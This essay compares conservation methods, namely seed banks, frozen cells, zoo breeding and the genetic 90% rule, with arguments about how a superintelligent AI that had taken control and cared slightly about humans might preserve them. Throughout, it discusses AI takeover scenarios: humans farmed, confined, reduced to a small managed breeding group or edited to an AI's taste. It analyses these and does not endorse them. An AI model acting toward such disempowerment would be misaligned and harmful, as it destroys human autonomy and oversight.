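# Seed banks, frozen zoos and captive breeding as evidence of what an AI that cares a little about humans would do

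## The comparison between conserving species and an AI keeping humans

Conservation means keeping species and their habitats from disappearing. A government may close a forest to loggers, a zoo may breed a few dozen animals in pens, and a laboratory may keep seeds, sperm or skin cells frozen for decades. All three can claim to have preserved a species, but protecting a forest where tigers live is very different from storing a tube of tiger cells, and it costs much more.

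Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use this range of outcomes to think about the future of humans. They imagine that an AI, or a group of AIs, far more capable than people has taken control of the world's resources and does not share its makers' aims. Many of these writers expect such an AI to kill everyone, mostly as a side effect of its mining and building. Others think it might care about humans slightly, much as an ordinary taxpayer cares about a rare frog. The comparison draws on people's long record of dealing with creatures they would mildly like to keep and could easily destroy. If people tend to choose frozen storage and captivity because these cost less than protecting habitat, then perhaps an AI would keep a small captive population of humans, or only a set of brain scans, which are hypothetical records detailed enough to study or run later as computer programs.

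### One frog and four ways to keep it

Conservationists classify their methods by whether they protect a species in its natural habitat or elsewhere. The Convention on Biological Diversity, the global treaty that came out of the 1992 Earth Summit, defines in situ conservation as conserving ecosystems and natural habitats, and maintaining and restoring viable populations in their natural surroundings. It defines ex situ conservation as conservation outside those habitats. Examples include storing seeds or cells, keeping animals in captivity and growing plants in gardens.

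The Ansel frog, a hypothetical species, lives only in one mountain valley, which a mining company wants. The prices below are also hypothetical.

| Option | Price a year | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Protected valley | $900,000 | Tens of thousands of frogs, with their streams, predators and parasites |
| Fenced reserve | $300,000 | A few thousand frogs in one marsh, behind a fence that keeps out rats |
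| Zoo colony | $120,000 | About a hundred frogs in tanks, whose keepers choose the matings |
| Frozen cells | $4,000 | Sperm and skin cells in liquid nitrogen, and no living frog |

The valley is clearly in situ and the colony and the freezer are clearly ex situ, but the fence is harder to classify. *Genetic management on the brink of extinction*, a study of the Vancouver Island marmot, counts predator-free enclosures in a species' native environment as in situ. The International Union for Conservation of Nature describes a gradient instead. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Ex situ Management for Species Conservation* (2014) define a population as ex situ when people restrict its movements, cut it off from many natural ecological processes and manage it to some degree, and place seed banks and frozen cells at the most artificial end. But many "wild" populations also depend on people who feed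 them, shoot their predators or treat their diseases. In *Bring the captive closer to the wild*, Pritchard, Fa and colleagues (2011) add that a changing climate may leave a reserve unfit for the species it exists to protect, and they suspect that the distinction may become obsolete.

Real programmes give some idea of whether the invented prices are sensible. Captive breeding programmes in Australia cost about A$200,000 a year on average, and up to A$1.2 million for some iconic species, according to *Modelling Genetic Benefits and Financial Costs of Integrating Biobanking*, a study of koalas. A closer match is *Integrating biobanking minimises inbreeding and produces significant cost benefits* (Howell, Frankham and colleagues, 2021), which models a century of captive breeding for the Oregon spotted frog, using the costs of an actual programme at the Greater Vancouver Zoo. Keeping 90% of the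 frog's original heterozygosity, a measure of genetic variety, would take 1,826 frogs and CAD$537 million over the hundred years with live animals alone. If keepers instead fertilised each new generation's eggs with frozen sperm from 58 founding males, they would need only 58 live females and CAD$21 million, of which freezing and laboratory fertilisation account for CAD$1.1 million.

Those totals include a century of assumed inflation, and the size of the larger colony depends on a pessimistic assumption about how many of its frogs contribute to the next generation. With the ratio that Howell and colleagues cite as the average for captive populations, the same target needs roughly 520 frogs, so the saving is smaller but still large. For the Ansel frog, this means that the order of prices in the table can change. A zoo colony large enough to keep most of the species' genetic variety, at an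 average of more than CAD$5 million a year, could easily cost more than a modest valley, and the colony in the table is cheap partly because it is small. Frozen sperm saves money in the model by reducing the number of living frogs needed, but it would be of little use without females to supply the eggs.

Treating the four options as rivals is a simplification, because some can be combined. *Continued collaboration of ex situ and in situ programs*, a study of the same Oregon frog, describes zoos that breed animals to restock the wild while other people deal with the threats there. A donor to the Ansel frog might sensibly pay for both the valley and the freezer.

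### The argument in steps

Writers who use the comparison rarely set it out in full. In steps, it runs like this:

1. An agent has a weak preference that something continue: it wishes the thing to go on, but holds the wish so lightly that it will pay only a small cost.
2. Several outcomes, at different prices, would count for that agent as the thing's continuing.
3. The agent takes the cheapest sufficient option, the least costly outcome that still counts, by the agent's own standard, as preserving the thing.
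4. People treat other species in this way. They care a little, and they settle for zoo colonies and stored seeds where habitat would cost more.
5. A powerful AI would have a weak preference that humans continue, and it too could satisfy the preference at several prices.
6. So the AI would store humans or confine them.

The word "weak" covers two separate things here, a limit on what the agent will pay and a standard for what it will accept. Suppose three donors have equally weak preferences as measured by money, each willing to give at most $150,000 a year to conserve the Ansel frog. The first is content if the frog's cells exist somewhere, and pays $4,000 a year to keep them frozen. The second wants living frogs, and pays $120,000 a year for a captive colony. The third thinks a frog in a tank is no longer the thing worth saving, and would fund only a fenced reserve. The reserve costs $300,000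 a year, which is over the limit, so the third donor pays nothing and the frog dies out if nobody else steps in.

The move to the cheapest option also assumes that preservation is all or nothing, so that once an outcome counts, a fuller version of it is worth nothing extra. Many people do not value things in that way. Write *v* for what an outcome is worth to an agent and *p* for its price. An agent that values outcomes by degrees will pass over a cheap option A for a dearer option B whenever

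*v*(B) − *v*(A) > *p*(B) − *p*(A).

If frozen cells cost a donor $4,000 a year and are worth $10,000 to them, while a living colony costs $120,000 and is worth $140,000, the donor buys the colony, because it leaves them $20,000 better off and the cells only $6,000. Such an agent chooses the cheapest form of conservation only when every fuller form adds less value than it adds to the price. This matters a lot for a very rich agent, which may consider the price difference between storing cells in a freezer and protecting a valley trivial.

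### What conservation records can settle

Conservation records can confirm or refute the factual claim that people settle for cheap forms of preservation (step 4). Budgets and maps show what governments and charities pay for. Surveys show whether the public would give more for wild animals than for captive ones, and hence whether they consider the colony sufficient. *Ark or park* (Dolman, Collar and colleagues, 2015) raises the possibility that captive breeding can drain motivation and money from protection in the wild. If that happens often, the cheap option helps to displace the expensive one. Pritchard and colleagues, however, complain that international law and funding favour in situ work so heavily that the largest international fund for biodiversity had no programme for ex situ conservation when they wrote. Their complaint counts against assuming that humans prefer freezers and cages,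 though a priority in a treaty is weaker evidence than money spent or land set aside.

Records of this kind can also test the first three steps as a description of people, by showing whether the options differ in price as much as the argument requires and whether donors who could afford more stop at the least that satisfies them. They cannot show that an AI would care about humans, that it would choose as people do, or what it would accept as humanity's survival. Even a perfect record of human stinginess would describe only people, whose choices are affected by budgets, boredom and elections. Applying it to an AI requires a separate argument that AIs and people are alike in the relevant ways.

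Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to reason about the AI directly in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that values a peculiar kind of symmetry and grant, for the sake of argument, that humans have it. Even then, they argue, the AI would probably farm humans, because letting them run about freely would not be the most efficient way to keep them alive and symmetrical. They compare this to egg producers, who wanted eggs and put hens in miserable conditions because that was the cheapest way to get them.

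Caged hens are a doubtful guide to how an AI with a weak preference for humans would treat them. Farmers cage hens to get more eggs for less money. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay, points out that a sufficiently advanced AI would have no use for humans, and so no such motive to exploit them. The frog in its tank is a closer comparison, because its keepers only want it to exist. But as with the hens, wanting humans to continue does not by itself determine how many there would be or how free they would be. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about the suggestion that an AI should spare humanity in case it later finds a use for people. It argues that this would at most justify keeping a small, genetically viable population, and hardly the upkeep of nearly eight billion people.

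### Why an AI might care at all

Those who expect an AI to care about humans at all base this mainly on how companies train it. Developers first train a language model on human writing, which is full of people's concern for one another, and then train it further to behave helpfully and kindly. Either stage might leave some real concern behind, even if the developers fail to give the system the values they intended. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes this view and compares such an AI to most people, who would not want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a guess of perhaps 85% for the chance that an AI would have some small motivation to keep humans alive, including the chance that other parties, such as aliens,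 would bargain with it for human lives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such preference. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they suggest that picking up preferences from whatever ideas happen to be around is a human quirk, perhaps due to peer pressure and tribal ancestry. They doubt that a preference acquired this way would survive once the AI began to reflect on and change itself. They add that kind behaviour during training is weak evidence of what the system would do with far more power and far more options.

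### The same comparison, for hope and for fear

People who find the comparison reassuring point out that humans try to save species even with limited money and knowledge. An AI would have more of both, they argue, so it should be able to protect humans easily. Yudkowsky and Soares report hearing this hope and answer it in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of If Anyone Builds It. Their main reply is that an AI's desires would be too strange to include anything like a love of nature. They also argue that humans conserve species selectively. People work to save the panda, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice, and many people would be glad if malaria mosquitoes went extinct.

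Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that those who preserve a species may want to change it. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. With good enough technology, they suggest, many people would want to alter the fly before preserving it, or at least make it administer an anaesthetic. An AI might likewise preserve humans in a version edited to its taste, for example without loneliness or music. This danger is separate from the risk that an AI would preserve humans using as few resources as possible, and devoting more resources to them would not remove it. A wealthy patron of the Ansel frog who disliked its croaking could pay for the entire valley and fill it with frogs altered to be silent.

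Both uses of the comparison appear in the discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. One commenter says that people devote some effort to preserving endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humanity in existence. Another agrees but adds that "we don't get to choose what existence means". They differ over how reassuring the facts about conservation are when the keeper, whether a donor or an AI, decides what counts as sufficient. Redwood Research's essay describes a possible outcome that fits both comments, in which an AI with a very slight wish to keep people alive houses them in a shelter while its industry boils the oceans.

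## Seed banks and frozen zoos: how storage works, what it costs and what it cannot hold

Frozen storage was the cheapest of the four ways to keep the Ansel frog, at $4,000 a year against $900,000 for the valley. Real prices for plants can differ by nearly as much, because most seeds already survive a dry or cold season and a seed bank only has to keep them alive for longer. Animals produce nothing like a seed, so laboratories freeze their cells instead, and turning a frozen cell into an animal is far harder than sowing a seed.

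### Drying, freezing and regrowing seeds

To stock a seed bank, collectors find a healthy plant population, wait for its seeds to ripen and take a few from each of many plants, since one parent's seeds carry only a small share of the population's genes. They leave most of the seed behind so that the plants can still reproduce. At the bank, staff clean the seeds and spread them in a room kept at about 15% relative humidity, roughly as dry as desert air. Over some weeks the seeds lose water until they are in balance with the air. For many species, water then makes up about 5% of the seeds' weight. Staff then seal the seeds in airtight containers and put them in a freezer at −20°C.

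Drying has to come before freezing because a moist seed would fill with ice crystals, which tear its cells. It also slows the chemical reactions that age the seed. A rule of thumb named after the seed physiologist James Harrington gives an idea of how much time a bank gains. Under Harrington's rule, a seed's storage life doubles for each fall of one percentage point in its moisture content, and doubles again for each fall of 5°C in temperature. If a seed lasts for a time *L*₀ at moisture *m*₀ and temperature *T*₀, then at moisture *m* and temperature *T* it lasts

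*L* = *L*₀ × 2^(*m*₀ − *m*) × 2^((*T*₀ − *T*)/5).

Drying seeds from 10% to 5% moisture doubles their lifespan five times, and cooling them from 20°C to 0°C doubles it another four times. Together, these changes multiply it by 2⁵ × 2⁴ = 512, so seeds that would have died after two years on a shelf would last about a thousand years.

The rule fits only a middle range of conditions. Below about 5% moisture, depending on the species, further drying gains little and may do harm. Each degree of cooling also gains less at low temperatures, so going from 0°C to −20°C would not bring the further sixteenfold gain that the rule predicts. NordGen's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Nordic countries' shared genebank, states more cautiously that well-dried seeds of the longest-lived species can stay viable for centuries at −18°C. Seeds of other species die sooner, and even within one variety, a batch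 that ripened badly or suffered from pests will not last as long.

A dead seed can look like a live one, so staff test the collection. Every few years they take out some seeds, set them on a damp surface and count how many sprout. When too few sprout, they sow part of what remains and harvest fresh seed. Regrowing takes land, labour and pollination, and it changes the collection a little each time, because plants that do badly in the bank's plot leave few seeds for the next round. Testing also uses up seed. A sample in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway contains 500 seeds on average. If a bank used 50 seeds in each test (an invented figure), a sample of that size would run out after ten tests.

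A seed bank therefore needs far less attention than a zoo, but it needs some for as long as anyone wants the species to last.

### Seeds that die when dried

Botanists call seeds that survive drying and freezing orthodox, and those that don't recalcitrant. Oaks, horse chestnuts, avocado, cacao and mango all have recalcitrant seeds. An orthodox seed dries out on the parent plant and is dormant when it falls, whereas a recalcitrant seed is still wet and already active. Sarah Wyse, who studied the problem at the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, told the conservation news site Mongabay that this is probably because a seed in a tropical rainforest has no winter or drought to wait out, and one that sprouts at once can fill a gap in the canopy before its competitors germinate.

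In 2018 Wyse, John Dickie and Kathy Willis estimated how many threatened plants cannot be stored in seed banks because their seeds do not survive drying. Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew's *New techniques needed to conserve seeds of many threatened species* (2018) gives their results and an earlier estimate by Wyse and Dickie for all plants. The last column below is the remainder.

| Group of plants | Cannot be banked by drying | Most that ordinary banks could hold |
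|---|---|---|
| All plants | about 8% | about 92% |
| Critically endangered | 36% | 64% |
| Endangered | 27% | 73% |
| Vulnerable | 35% | 65% |
| All tree species | 33% | 67% |

Nobody has tested whether most of these species' seeds tolerate drying, so the team trained a statistical model on Kew's records of nearly 20,000 plants to predict it from a species' relatives, habitat and seed size. The percentages are therefore estimates, but modest errors would not close the gap between 8% and 36%. Wyse attributed the gap to the large number of rainforest trees on the list of threatened species. The model predicted that ordinary banks could hold all but a very few crop relatives and medicinal plants.

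Governments set a target of conserving 75% of threatened plant species outside their habitats by 2020. Even if banks collected every species whose seeds survive drying, none of the three threatened groups in the table would reach 75%, so ordinary seed banking could not have met the target alone.

The substitute is cryopreservation, storage at the temperature of liquid nitrogen (−196°C). A technician cuts the tiny embryo out of the seed and freezes it very fast, usually after treating it with chemicals that help its water set like glass instead of forming crystals. After thawing, the embryo has to grow on a sterile nutrient jelly until it can live in soil. Each step may need adjusting for each species. Wyse told Mongabay that the method saves as much space as ordinary banking but costs more and takes much more research and labour. Kew hoped to develop a general procedure for recalcitrant seeds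 and to build a dedicated storage facility for them.

This weakens the assumption that a cheap form of storage is always available. Wyse and her co-authors warned against relying on ex situ methods at all for rainforest trees, and suggested that protecting the forest may be the only feasible tool. Keeping the habitat may then be the cheapest option that is sufficient for such a tree. Corlett is more hopeful in *Achieving zero extinction for land plants*. He argues that every plant species that needs conserving can be conserved by at least one method, whether a reserve, a garden, a seed bank or liquid nitrogen storage, but he agrees that no single method works for all.

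### Frozen cells and the northern white rhino

The best-known store of animal cells is the Frozen Zoo at the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance in California. It keeps living cells, along with sperm, eggs and embryos from some species. To make a cell line, a technician takes a small piece of an animal's skin, grows the cells in a dish until there are millions, adds a chemical that limits ice damage and freezes the cells in vials in liquid nitrogen. When thawed decades later, the cells will start dividing again.

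Thawed skin cells will only make more skin cells, however. To produce an animal, a laboratory has to clone one. It takes an egg from a female, removes the nucleus, which holds most of the egg's genes, and puts a thawed cell in its place. If the egg begins to develop, a vet transfers the embryo into a female's womb at the right point in her cycle, and she has to carry it, give birth and produce milk. When a species is nearly gone, its own females are too few or too precious for this, so the laboratory uses the eggs and wombs of a more common relative. The two species have to be closely related enough for the pregnancy to succeed. If a species has no such relative, there could be thousands of vials of its cells in storage and no known way to produce an animal from them. A clone made using another species' egg also gets its mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy and carry a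 few genes of their own, mainly from the egg donor.

Frozen sperm and embryos allow a shorter route, but they still need a womb, as the attempt to save the northern white rhino shows. The last male of this central African subspecies died in 2018. The two remaining females, Najin and her daughter Fatu, live under guard at the Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya. In *Kenya*, the travel writer Beauvoisin (2026) describes meeting them there and reports that they were still the only two. BioRescue, an international group of scientists, began collecting the females' eggs in August 2019. It reports that it fertilised them with frozen sperm from dead males and soon had its first two embryos.

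Neither Najin nor Fatu can carry a pregnancy naturally, so the group uses southern white rhinos, a closely related and far more numerous subspecies, as surrogate mothers. A bull living with the surrogates helps the team tell when a female is ready to receive an embryo. In late 2023 the group achieved the first rhino pregnancy from laboratory fertilisation, in a trial with a southern white embryo. BioRescue (2025) then reported three transfers of northern white embryos, in July 2024, December 2024 and May 2025, without a lasting pregnancy. After the December transfer the surrogate's womb showed some changes, but analysis could not confirm any northern white DNA. Three more attempts in the second half of 2025 also failed, according to *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026), an update from Safari Park Dvůr Králové, the Czech zoo where both females were born.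 By April 2026 the group had produced 39 embryos and made six transfers, but had no calf.

The method could still work after six failures. The zoo points out that laboratory fertilisation in humans took more than 100 attempts to succeed. But those doctors could always find more patients, whereas the rhino team's recent eggs all come from Fatu, and each collection in 2025 and early 2026 yielded about one embryo. Researchers in Osaka and Berlin are trying to overcome the shortage by turning ordinary body cells into stem cells, which can develop into many types of cell, and growing eggs from those. If they succeed, a frozen skin sample could supply eggs as well as genes. The embryo would still have to grow inside a southern white rhino, and the calf would grow up among southern whites, with at most two northern white females to learn from about anything specific to its own kind.

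### A ferret cloned from a 1988 sample

The black-footed ferret, a small predator of the North American prairie, is the clearest success for frozen cells. People believed it extinct until a last population turned up near Meeteetse, Wyoming, in the 1980s, and wildlife managers took the survivors into captivity. All later ferrets descended from seven animals, according to Revive & Restore, an organisation that promotes genetic technology in conservation and helped clone the ferret. A group that small loses genetic variety through inbreeding, and no choice of matings within it can restore what is lost.

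In 1988 biologists took tissue from Willa, a female black-footed ferret with no descendants in the line bred from the seven founders, and the Frozen Zoo kept it. Her samples contain three times the genetic diversity found in the current population, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024). Her first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born to a domestic ferret in 2020 and was the first clone of an endangered American species. Elizabeth Ann could not reproduce, Smithsonian magazine reported. Two more clones, Antonia and Noreen, were born in 2023. Antonia mated with an ordinary captive male called Urchin and had three young in June 2024, two of which survived. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins* describes further litters descended from Antonia, Noreen and Antonia's first offspring. Elizabeth Ann and Noreen have since died, but Willa's genes are now in living animals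 that can pass them on.

Getting from the tissue sample to a clone that bred took 35 years, and the project used living ferrets at every stage. Domestic ferrets carried the embryos, a captive colony supplied a mate, and keepers had long practice in raising the young. The frozen cells repaired a population that other people had kept going at far greater expense, much as the frozen sperm did in Howell and colleagues' model of the Oregon spotted frog. On its own, Willa's sample could have produced only copies of one female. The rhino's living population has almost gone, and the same kind of material has so far produced no animal.

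Cloning also doesn't remove whatever was killing the species. In 2024 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had no plans to release Antonia or her young. A survey in August 2026 found no ferrets at Meeteetse, where managers had released captive-bred ferrets into the wild. Koshmrl (2026) names plague and drought as the suspected causes in *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse*.

### What storage costs

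The Svalbard seed vault has the clearest cost figures. It lies inside a mountain on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, where frozen ground reduces the work of cooling the seeds to −18°C. Norway spent about €8.3 million on building it and about €20 million on a later upgrade, after meltwater leaked into the entrance tunnel. Running it costs about €1 million a year, roughly the invented price of the Ansel frog's valley. Xinhua's *Svalbard Seed Vault stores over 1.4 mln seed samples* (2026) reports that the vault held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, which puts the running cost at about €0.70 per sample per year.

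Seventy cents covers only the last step, though. Svalbard holds spare copies of other genebanks' collections, and those genebanks pay to collect, dry, test and regrow the seeds. The vault has no permanent staff on site, and Arranz (2026), in *Fuad Gaši, coordinator of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, reports that its door opens only three times a year. Each sample also represents only a small part of a species, since one crop can account for thousands of samples, each from a different variety or place.

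The most quoted comparison for wild plants is De-Zhu Li and Hugh Pritchard's estimate, in *The science and economics of ex situ plant conservation* (2009), that storing seeds as insurance against extinction can be done for as little as 1% of the cost of in situ conservation. That figure is the favourable end of a range, and Li and Pritchard note that costs depend on the species, the method and how long the seeds have to last. A plant with orthodox seeds that ripen together beside a road is much cheaper to bank than a rainforest tree that needs cryopreservation.

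The ratio also depends on how many species a reserve protects. Suppose a reserve costs 100 units a year and banking one plant species costs 1. If the reserve protects a single threatened plant species, banking is a hundred times cheaper. If it protects 150, banking them all would cost 150 units, so the reserve is cheaper, and it also protects birds, insects and soil fungi. Habitat can therefore be the cheaper way to keep a whole community of species even if the estimate of 1% per species is right. Stored seeds are worth as much as the living plants only if somebody later has land to sow them on, which means paying for habitat too, possibly damaged habitat that needs restoring first.

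For animals, the expensive stage is getting something out of the freezer. The German government provided up to about €6 million over six years for the rhino programme, according to *World's first successful embryo transfer in rhinos*, a statement from Leibniz-IZW, the Berlin wildlife research institute that leads it. That is about €1 million a year, and other donors contributed more. Svalbard keeps over a million seed samples cold for much the same annual sum, which for one subspecies of rhino has paid for part of an attempt that has yet to produce a calf. Any comparison between the cost of a freezer and the cost of a forest should therefore include the cost of recovery, multiplied by the chance that somebody will ever want it. An agent content for the cells just to exist would leave that cost out.

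### Whether these stores are precedents for weak concern

Svalbard is the most famous of these stores, but it is poor evidence of how people treat things they care about only slightly, because its contents are useful to them. It accepts only species that matter for food and agriculture, and plant breeders need old varieties when a new disease or a drier climate defeats the current ones. The vault now serves more than 130 genebanks free of charge. Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports that Ukraine sent 773 samples of buckwheat and other crops in October, its first contribution since Russia's full-scale invasion. A country at war has good reasons to keep a second copy of its crops abroad. Fuad Gaši, the vault's coordinator, describes its work as preserving the history of agriculture, so usefulness may not be the only motive, but it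 is the criterion for what the vault accepts. The parallel would be an AI that kept humans because they were useful to it, not one with a weak preference for them.

Kew's Millennium Seed Bank, in southern England, fits the comparison better. It is the world's largest bank of wild plant seeds, with 90,000 collections in 2018, and many of its species have no present use to anyone. The government provides about a third of Kew's income, and much of the rest comes from donors, members and visitors who will never get anything back from a stored wildflower. Kew's motives are still mixed, since its priorities for banking include economically important plants. The northern white rhino is a purer case because, apart from a little tourism and research, nobody's food or income depends on restoring it.

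The people who run these stores treat frozen material as a means of getting living populations back, and have not been content just to store it. Wyse described seed banks as a last backstop and a source of plants for restoring wild populations. BioRescue aims to return northern white rhinos to their original range. The wider public may agree: a study that BioRescue published in February 2026 found broad support in the Czech Republic, Germany and Italy for using assisted reproduction in conservation, provided it accompanied habitat protection and zoo breeding. On this evidence, step 3 of the argument is a poor description of the people who run the stores.

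Botanists and rhino vets care a great deal about the species they work to save, so they are the wrong people for testing a claim about weak preferences. A better test is a minister who has never heard of a plant and learns that its seeds are safe in a bank. *Botanic Gardens and Genetic Conservation*, a 2009 review, recalls that many conservationists resisted ex situ methods, largely because they feared that stored seeds might draw effort away from habitat, or even persuade governments that protecting it was unnecessary. That fear alone does not show that any government has dropped a reserve because it had a seed bank.

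Plants are also some evidence that a low price is not enough to win support for conservation. Corlett notes that they are much cheaper and easier to conserve than animals, yet receive far less support than vertebrates. If people with limited goodwill bought the most preservation they could for their money, they would start with plants.

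## Zoos and captive breeding: how few animals are kept, and how they are managed

Frozen cells need little beyond liquid nitrogen, but captive animals grow old and need food, medical care and enclosures that other animals could use. Anyone keeping a species going in captivity therefore has a reason to keep few animals, and zoo biologists have a rule for how few are enough. The rule matters for the comparison with AI because writers who imagine humans in captivity tend to picture a small but genetically viable group, and the rule gives a size for that group.

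### The 90% rule

Many genes come in several variants. A population's gene diversity is the chance that two copies of a gene, drawn at random from it, are different variants. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so a rare variant can fail to reach the next generation by chance. Such losses hardly matter in a herd of ten thousand, but they add up in a herd of thirty. Before long, every possible mate in the small herd is a relative, and inbreeding tends to increase infertility, disease and early death.

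Michael Soulé and three colleagues proposed a limit to the loss of gene diversity in *The Millennium Ark* (1986). The first 19 European breeding programmes followed their framework and aimed to keep 90% of the wild population's gene diversity for 200 years without bringing in animals from outside, according to *Genomics-informed management of ex situ populations* (van Oosterhout, Helsen and colleagues, 2026). Later writers usually give the period as 100 years, and *Individuals Matter*, a 2022 study of zoo ethics, describes this shorter version as the goal of the global and regional zoo associations. The period is a guess at how long the animals may have to wait for release. Taronga, an Australian zoo organisation, wants its animals to be fit for release whenever conditions in the wild allow, even if that takes a century.

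How fast a population loses genetic variety depends on which animals breed as well as on how many there are. If 5 males father all the young of 45 females, half of the young's genes come from those 5 males. Biologists therefore use the effective population size, which is the size of an ideal randomly mating population that would lose variety as fast as the real one does. For a group with *m* breeding males and *f* breeding females, it is roughly 4*mf*/(*m* + *f*), which comes to 18 for this herd of 50. Unequal family sizes and swings in population size reduce it further. Leus, Traylor-Holzer and Lacy (2011) note in *Genetic and demographic population management in zoos and aquariums* that the effective size is generally much smaller than the true one.

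An ideal population of effective size *N*ₑ has 2*N*ₑ copies of each gene. Two copies drawn from the next generation have a chance of 1/(2*N*ₑ) of descending from the same copy in this one, so the population loses that fraction of its remaining gene diversity in each generation. After *t* generations,

*H*ₜ/*H*₀ = (1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))^*t*,

where *H*₀ is the gene diversity at the start and *H*ₜ what remains. Setting the left side to 0.9 and solving for the effective size gives

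*N*ₑ = 1/(2 × (1 − 0.9^(1/*t*))).

For an animal with a ten-year generation, a century is ten generations. The tenth root of 0.9 is 0.9895, so *N*ₑ = 1/(2 × 0.0105), or about 48. In general, under the rule, a population needs an effective size of a little under five for every generation it has to last, so species with longer generations need fewer animals.

| Population | Period | Generations | Effective size needed | Headcount |
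|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansel frog, 3-year generation | 100 years | 33 | 158 | about 530 |
| Animal with a 10-year generation | 100 years | 10 | 48 | about 160 |
| Humans, 27-year generation | 100 years | 3.7 | 18 | about 60 |
| Humans, 27-year generation | 10,000 years | 370 | 1,760 | about 5,900 |

The last column assumes that the effective size is 0.3 of the headcount. This ratio varies greatly between species, as van Oosterhout and colleagues point out, so these headcounts are only rough. On the same assumption, the Ansel frog's colony of about a hundred would keep only 57% of its gene diversity over a century.

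### Sixty people

The human rows are illustrative figures calculated for this comparison from assumed values for the generation length and the ratio, not estimates from the literature. By these figures, an AI that applied the zoo rule to humanity could meet it with sixty people, and even the population for 10,000 years is fewer than one in a million of the people now alive.

The two figures differ mainly because they assume different time horizons. The 90% rule allows a steady loss of genetic diversity, and a population that just meets it for one century will have 81% left after two and 35% after ten. By the year 10,000, a group of sixty would have almost none left. An agent that wanted humans to continue indefinitely would need a much larger group than one that wanted them to last until some later decision, unless it could add new genes from storage.

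The formula also leaves out the diversity lost when the group is founded. A group of *n* unrelated founders carries at most 1 − 1/(2*n*) of the gene diversity of its source population. With five founders, the whole 10% allowance is gone before the first birth. The seven founders of today's black-footed ferrets could have carried at most 93%. With twenty human founders, the effective size needed for a century rises from 18 to 23, and the headcount to nearly 80.

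The calculation also leaves out epidemics, fires and runs of births of the same sex, any of which could wipe out sixty people living in one place. It leaves out culture too. Sixty people could keep up only a few of the world's languages, and could not keep up most of its trades. Because the calculation measures genes and not welfare, its answer is the same whether the sixty live in a pleasant village or in cells where keepers decide who has children with whom.

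A century is a lenient test for a species that breeds as slowly as humans. Van Oosterhout and colleagues ran 1,080 computer simulations of captive populations with two, five or twenty founders. Genetic damage hardly showed for about three generations, which for humans is about 80 years. The harm from inbreeding peaked at around the tenth generation, or about 270 years, and even the populations that survived never fully regained the health and fertility of their wild ancestors. The dates for humans are loose, because the simulations modelled generic zoo animals and the lag varies between species. But a keeper who inspected its people after a hundred years could easily find them healthy and conclude that the group was large enough.

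### From the studbook to the mating

Zoos rarely have room for as many animals as a carelessly bred population would need, so they try to raise the effective population size by controlling which animals breed. A coordinator keeps a studbook, which records every animal in the programme with its parents, sex, birth, death and current zoo. Software uses the studbook to calculate the kinship of each pair of animals, which is the chance that copies of a gene taken at random from each descend from the same ancestral copy. Kinship is 1/4 for full siblings, 0 for unrelated animals, and 1/2 for an animal paired with itself.

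The coordinator then ranks the animals by mean kinship, which is an animal's average kinship with every member of the population, including itself. Suppose a colony of Ansel frogs consists of four siblings and one unrelated frog. Each sibling's mean kinship is (1/2 + 3 × 1/4 + 0)/5 = 0.25, and the unrelated frog's is (1/2)/5 = 0.1. The colony's gene diversity is 1 minus the average of the five values, or 78% of the valley's. The unrelated frog carries genes that no other frog in the colony has, so it gets priority for breeding.

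In a larger population the coordinator matches animals of similar mean kinship. Leus and colleagues explain that this works better than just keeping relatives apart. When an animal with rare genes mates with one whose genes are common, their young carry both, and keepers can no longer favour the rare genes without also spreading the common ones. The chosen partners often live in different zoos, so one of them has to travel. Keepers stop the other animals from breeding by separating the sexes, by hormonal contraception or by castration.

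In simulations, Van Oosterhout and colleagues found far fewer extinctions when managers minimised kinship than when animals paired at random. The system suits species that have small litters, whose members keepers can tell apart and whose matings they can control. It works poorly for animals kept in shoals or colonies, and a genetically ideal pairing fails if the two animals will not mate. Human captives would meet all three conditions for keeping a studbook, but they would hardly be willing to mate with the partners chosen for them.

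### Surplus animals

Once a programme fills its enclosures, every birth requires a death or a place elsewhere. Zoos have mostly responded by preventing births. Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2026), in *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos*, followed 774 mammal populations in North America and Europe from 1970 to 2023 and found that the share of old animals rose while the share of juveniles fell. The proportion of females that were breeding declined in 49% of the North American populations and 68% of the European ones. Better care also contributes to the ageing, since most zoo animals now probably outlive their wild relatives. Contraception itself adds slightly to the crowding. The Max Planck Society's *Contraception and castration increase lifespan in mammals* reports that blocking reproduction lengthens life by about 10% on average, based on evidence that includes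 117 species in zoos.

In *Facing Truths About Population Management*, Clauss, Abraham and colleagues argue that a small population will eventually die out if its managers plan only enough births to replace the animals it loses. Suppose a zoo programme loses six animals a year and arranges matings that would produce exactly six young if all went well. Some matings fail, so the population shrinks. The remaining animals are older and therefore less fertile, so more matings fail the next year. A programme can avoid this only by planning for an average number of failures, but then it will have too many young in up to half of the years. Private owners may take a few of the extra animals, and a few may go to the wild if there is habitat for them. For the rest, Clauss and colleagues recommend humanely killing healthy animals, which zoo managers call controlled mortality.

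Many of the people making this argument work in zoos, and all but one of Meireles's team declare ties to them. They know the constraints well, but they take the number of enclosures more or less as given. The team's demographic records do not show why each animal died, so the team cannot directly compare culled and unculled populations. Hoofed mammals, for which culling and sale meet less resistance, had the lowest share of old animals and the highest share of breeding females, which hints at the effect culling may have.

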